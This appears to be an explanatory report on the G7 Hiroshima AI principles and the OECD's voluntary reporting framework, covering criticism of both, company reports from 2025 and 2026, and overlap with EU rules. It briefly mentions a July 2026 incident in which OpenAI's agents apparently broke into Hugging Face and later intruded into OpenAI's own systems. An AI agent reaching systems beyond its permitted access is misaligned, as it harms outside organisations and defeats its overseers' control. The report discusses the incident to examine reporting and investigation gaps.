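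Hiroshima principle 4 is the most relevant after the break-in, because it covers incident reports and dangerous unintended capabilities. OpenAI published a first account on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August. This is broadly what the principle encourages, but the G7 sets no deadline or required contents for a report. OECD principle 1.5 supports co-operation with other affected organisations, and OpenAI did work with Hugging Face on the investigation. Neither text requires a company to notify or compensate the victim of an incident.

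Neither text requires an independent investigation of an incident. The "independent external testing" in Hiroshima principle 1 concerns a system's risks, not the causes of an incident. OpenAI chose to invite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR (2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

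Binding law did not fill this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that, according to California officials, the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. GovAI recommends requiring such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and extending reporting duties to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Extending Hiroshima principle 2 to the period before deployment would be a similar change.

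### Scholarly criticism and the case for general wording

Sanchez-Graells objects that the G7 tells organisations to act "commensurate to the risks" without explaining how to assess risks or sort them into levels. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to follow the principles. He sees Hiroshima principle 9, on the world's greatest challenges, as a purely political aspiration that most developers of generative AI would struggle to show they had met. He also criticises the G7 for treating legal compliance as an afterthought. Data protection and copyright law already bind companies, yet principle 11 mainly covers measures that the G7 encourages. He thinks the Code's more detailed measures provide most of the value.

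Habuka and Socol de la Osa find even the Code too vague to be of much practical use at present. They propose standard formats for transparency reports and incident sharing, as well as common procedures for repeated audits. They also want the G7 to consider explanations and remedies for people harmed by AI, including quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. They suggest shifting the burden of proof so that victims would not always have to show how a system caused their loss. This would go well beyond OECD principle 1.3, which helps people challenge an output but not obtain a remedy.

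Defenders of the Hiroshima process answer that general wording allows countries with different laws to use the same text. Natorski (2025) explains in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it is up to states to turn non-binding commitments like these into law. The Canadian official Mark Schaan said, in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, that the principles would look different in the EU's AI Act and in Canada's proposed AI law. In *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the Japanese official Hiroshi Yoshida said that interoperable rules do not require every country to take the same action.

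CSIS presents this as a deliberate Japanese strategy to connect countries with different values and legal systems. Callegari and Alaamer (2025), of the World Economic Forum, also value the process as a flexible framework that can link diverse national approaches. Some evidence supports this view. Japan built the principles into its guidelines for business, and European lawmakers credited the Code while writing a much stricter kind of law.

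Wide acceptance can also mean that a text requires little. Sanchez-Graells found it striking that the EU and the United Kingdom both supported the principles while taking nearly opposite approaches to regulation, and took this as a sign of how much the principles leave open. The case for leaving matters open to gain wide acceptance is strongest where legal systems differ, such as on remedies and liability. It is weaker for the missing threshold and the lack of a common incident format, because the G7 could specify both in a voluntary text without requiring any country to change its laws.

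## How does the OECD put the Hiroshima commitments into practice?

The OECD runs a voluntary questionnaire, the reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they apply the G7's Code of Conduct. It publishes their answers but does not certify them. Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026. The reports contain a lot of detail about the safety practices companies say they have, but little evidence of how well those practices work.

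### From a survey of governments to a questionnaire for companies

The OECD's first task in the Hiroshima process was to survey the G7 governments in mid-2023 about generative AI. The governments ranked disinformation as the greatest risk, followed by copyright infringement, threats to privacy, and bias and discrimination, according to remarks by Canada's privacy commissioner on openparliament.ca. The opportunities the G7 ministers identified from the survey included higher productivity, innovation, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

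The OECD described the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. They came from a handful of governments, so the ranking is better evidence of political priorities than of how large each risk is. None of the top four risks involves weapons or models that copy themselves, although the G7 included both in the Code's list of dangers a few months later.

The G7 needed information from companies to monitor the Code. Its leaders had promised monitoring tools in October 2023, but the G7 has no secretariat to run them. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, ministers committed to developing the tools with the OECD's support. The G7's digital working group, under Italy's presidency, then asked the OECD to design a system, and the leaders repeated the ministers' commitment in their Apulia Communiqué.

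The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from business, academia and civil society, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and France and Italy had no participants.

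After the pilot, the OECD planned to build an online form and to compare its draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to repeat work. It launched the framework on 7 February 2025 in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

### How reporting works

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI can report if they are based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the most detailed independent account of the system. It points out that the rule excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process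 through its Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) are in the EU, and it is unclear whether the EU's own adherence makes their companies eligible.

The OECD is much less strict about which technology qualifies. For reporting purposes, it defines "advanced AI systems" in almost the same words as the Recommendation uses for AI systems in general. The G7 had not specified how advanced a system must be, and the OECD's definition in effect covers almost any AI system. For example, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed a 14-page report in 2025, which Bogen and colleagues list alongside those of Google and OpenAI.

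The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions. The OECD grouped them into seven themes, which together cover the Code's eleven actions:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the organisation finds and assesses risks, for example through testing and incident reports.
2. Risk management and information security: what it does about security vulnerabilities, privacy incidents and similar problems.
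3. Transparency reporting: whether it publishes clear documents on what its systems can do and where they fall short.
4. Organisational governance and incident management: what policies it has, and what it tells the public about them.
5. Content authentication and provenance: how it lets users know that content comes from AI.
6. Research and investment: how it supports work on AI safety and on risks to society.
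7. Human and global interests: how it tries to spread the benefits of AI and improve users' understanding.

The OECD wants organisations to explain their methods rather than just answer yes or no. It publishes the reports on its website, accepts new ones at any time and invites organisations to update theirs every year. The OECD's introductory page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes the system as a standard way for organisations to "demonstrate their alignment" with the Code. That wording is generous, because the OECD designed the questionnaire to document practices rather than evaluate them, so a published report doesn't prove that a company follows the Code.

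### How the OECD monitors its own Principles

The reporting framework tracks the Code of Conduct, not the OECD AI Principles. For the Principles, the OECD mainly follows what governments do, because governments signed up to them. It surveys Adherents for its periodic reviews, such as the one that led to the 2024 revision. Between reviews, it tracks national progress through its online policy observatory, as the OECD's *Generative AI Issues* explains. It also publishes an index of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation.

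The observatory includes a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry for the Hiroshima process is the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and the entry form has a field for the relevant OECD AI Principles.

A list of a country's laws and strategies is weak evidence of whether companies there build safe systems, and company reports are not designed to record what the G7 governments have done to promote the Code.

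One link between the two kinds of monitoring is the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public collection of methods for building and checking AI systems. Since May 2026, organisations have been able to cite tools from the catalogue in their Hiroshima reports and contribute new ones. A small company that reads a competitor's report can then look up the cited tools and try them.

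The OECD has also aligned the reporting framework with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, so a company that follows the guidance should already have much of the material it needs for a Hiroshima report. Due diligence here means a company's continuing effort to find, prevent and deal with harm that its business may cause. Two OECD committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026). One was the digital policy committee, which is also responsible for the Recommendation.

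In the first round of reports, organisations drew on frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU's AI Act to classify risks, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of its own analysis.

### The reports of 2025

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the OECD gives a total of 25 for the year. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 24 and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Three G7 members (France, Italy and the United Kingdom) had none. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all reported, but Meta is not on the list.

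Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Many organisations used red-teaming, often with help from AI tools. Developers of highly capable models had also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Larger technology companies were generally ahead, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole.

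The results on AI-generated content were weaker. Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design, but watermarks and similar tools were still not widely used outside some large firms. Companies had done better at letting people know when they are dealing with AI, the OECD's older request, than at helping them recognise AI-generated content, as the G7 more recently asked.

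Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts, so outsiders could learn less about their models. Companies commonly had contact with governments and academics, but their contact with civil society was less developed.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and described their reasons for volunteering in an OECD blog post, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Some companies wanted to show international bodies that they followed global norms, while others hoped to influence future regulation, reassure business clients or appeal to students looking for jobs. Many found the preparation as valuable as the published report, because their legal, technical and management staff had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This is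 probably the best evidence that reporting leads to changes inside companies, although it comes only from companies that chose to take part.

### Criticisms of the first round

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. They recruited respondents through channels such as LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the survey gathered opinions from an unrepresentative sample. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. Bogen and colleagues support the framework overall but have substantial criticisms of it.

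The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the others mixed the two or took another approach. Microsoft's report is 60 pages long and Anthropic's is ten. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Because they may later change or delete these documents, readers cannot easily trace how a company's practices have developed.

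The answers also contained little evidence. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The OECD was partly at fault, because it often asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. For instance, companies said they had policies on privacy but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of a model's answers.

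Some leading model developers were among the vaguest. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more, and may instead refer readers to documents they have already published. This is a serious weakness because the G7 wrote the Code particularly for those companies.

Even among the seventeen organisations that had joined the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half filed a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could strengthen the incentives to report by counting a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

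Scores or rankings would be another way to reward good practice, but participants have resisted them. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system in June 2025, several people at the meeting objected strongly, fearing that it would discourage participation and lead companies to write their reports to score well. The objection has some merit, because a company that admits a failure could score lower than one that hides it. But without any comparison, a company with excellent practices gains little over one with a well-written report. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

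### Version 2.0 and the pledges of May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It dealt with several of these complaints:

| Problem in the first round | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Organisations did not know whether to answer as developers or deployers | Model developers, application developers and deployers can each focus on the questions for their role |
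| Answers were hard to compare | Several questions combine tick-boxes with written explanations |
| Small organisations lacked the time and staff | A simpler and more structured form |
| The technology had moved on | Questions about AI agents |
| Few figures and no outside checks | No change announced |

The tick-boxes are probably the most useful change in Version 2.0. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November 2026, explains that readers can now see how many organisations report a practice as well as how each one carries it out. But a ticked box is still an organisation's own claim, and about as hard to verify as before.

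At the launch, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report using the new version. Fourteen, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had already reported in 2025. Most of the others were new, among them the French developer Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP. Google and Anthropic had reported in 2025 but were not on the list of pledges, though they could still report again.

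By the end of September, 31 organisations had reported. It is unclear how many of them were among the 55 that had pledged to, but at least 24 of the 55 had not yet done so. The OECD had originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

### What the 2026 reports contain on AI agents

The clearest results so far from version 2.0 concern AI agents, systems that can use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The OECD's blog post *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy such agents. Some have a handful of research agents for internal use, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

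Of these 26 organisations, 20 describe specific ways to identify the risks of agents, and 16 explain how they manage those risks over a system's lifecycle. Only eight describe assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can read and the other systems it can reach. One of the eight is a business with fewer than ten employees, so this kind of assessment doesn't require a large safety team.

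The most worrying of the three figures is that only eight organisations reported assessing whole systems. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the danger came from what OpenAI's agents could reach as well as from what the models could do, and a test of the model alone would not have covered the agents' access. Some of the other 18 organisations may also assess whole systems, but the OECD can count only what they chose to report.

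The timing of reports is another limitation. Bogen and colleagues had proposed that organisations update their reports after a major incident, a large jump in capability or a move into a new area of use, but the OECD still invites updates only once a year. A company that suffers a serious incident the day after it reports could therefore leave its account of its safeguards unchanged for months.

### Overlap with EU rules

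Companies that operate in Europe may find the questionnaire easier to complete, because EU law already requires some of the same information. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The results, presented in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), show that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly.

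The second percentage applies only to the questions counted in the first, so about 46% of the whole questionnaire aligns strongly or partially with the EU rules. Roughly another third of the questions cover subjects that the EU regulates but do not closely match its requirements, and a fifth fall outside the EU rules.

Ségerie and Salter see this as good news for companies, which can reuse the evidence they prepare for the EU. Companies would save less work in the other direction, because a Hiroshima report contains whatever a company chooses to disclose and would be a poor substitute for the documents that EU law requires. The report's advantage is that anyone can read it, including customers and researchers in countries with no AI law.
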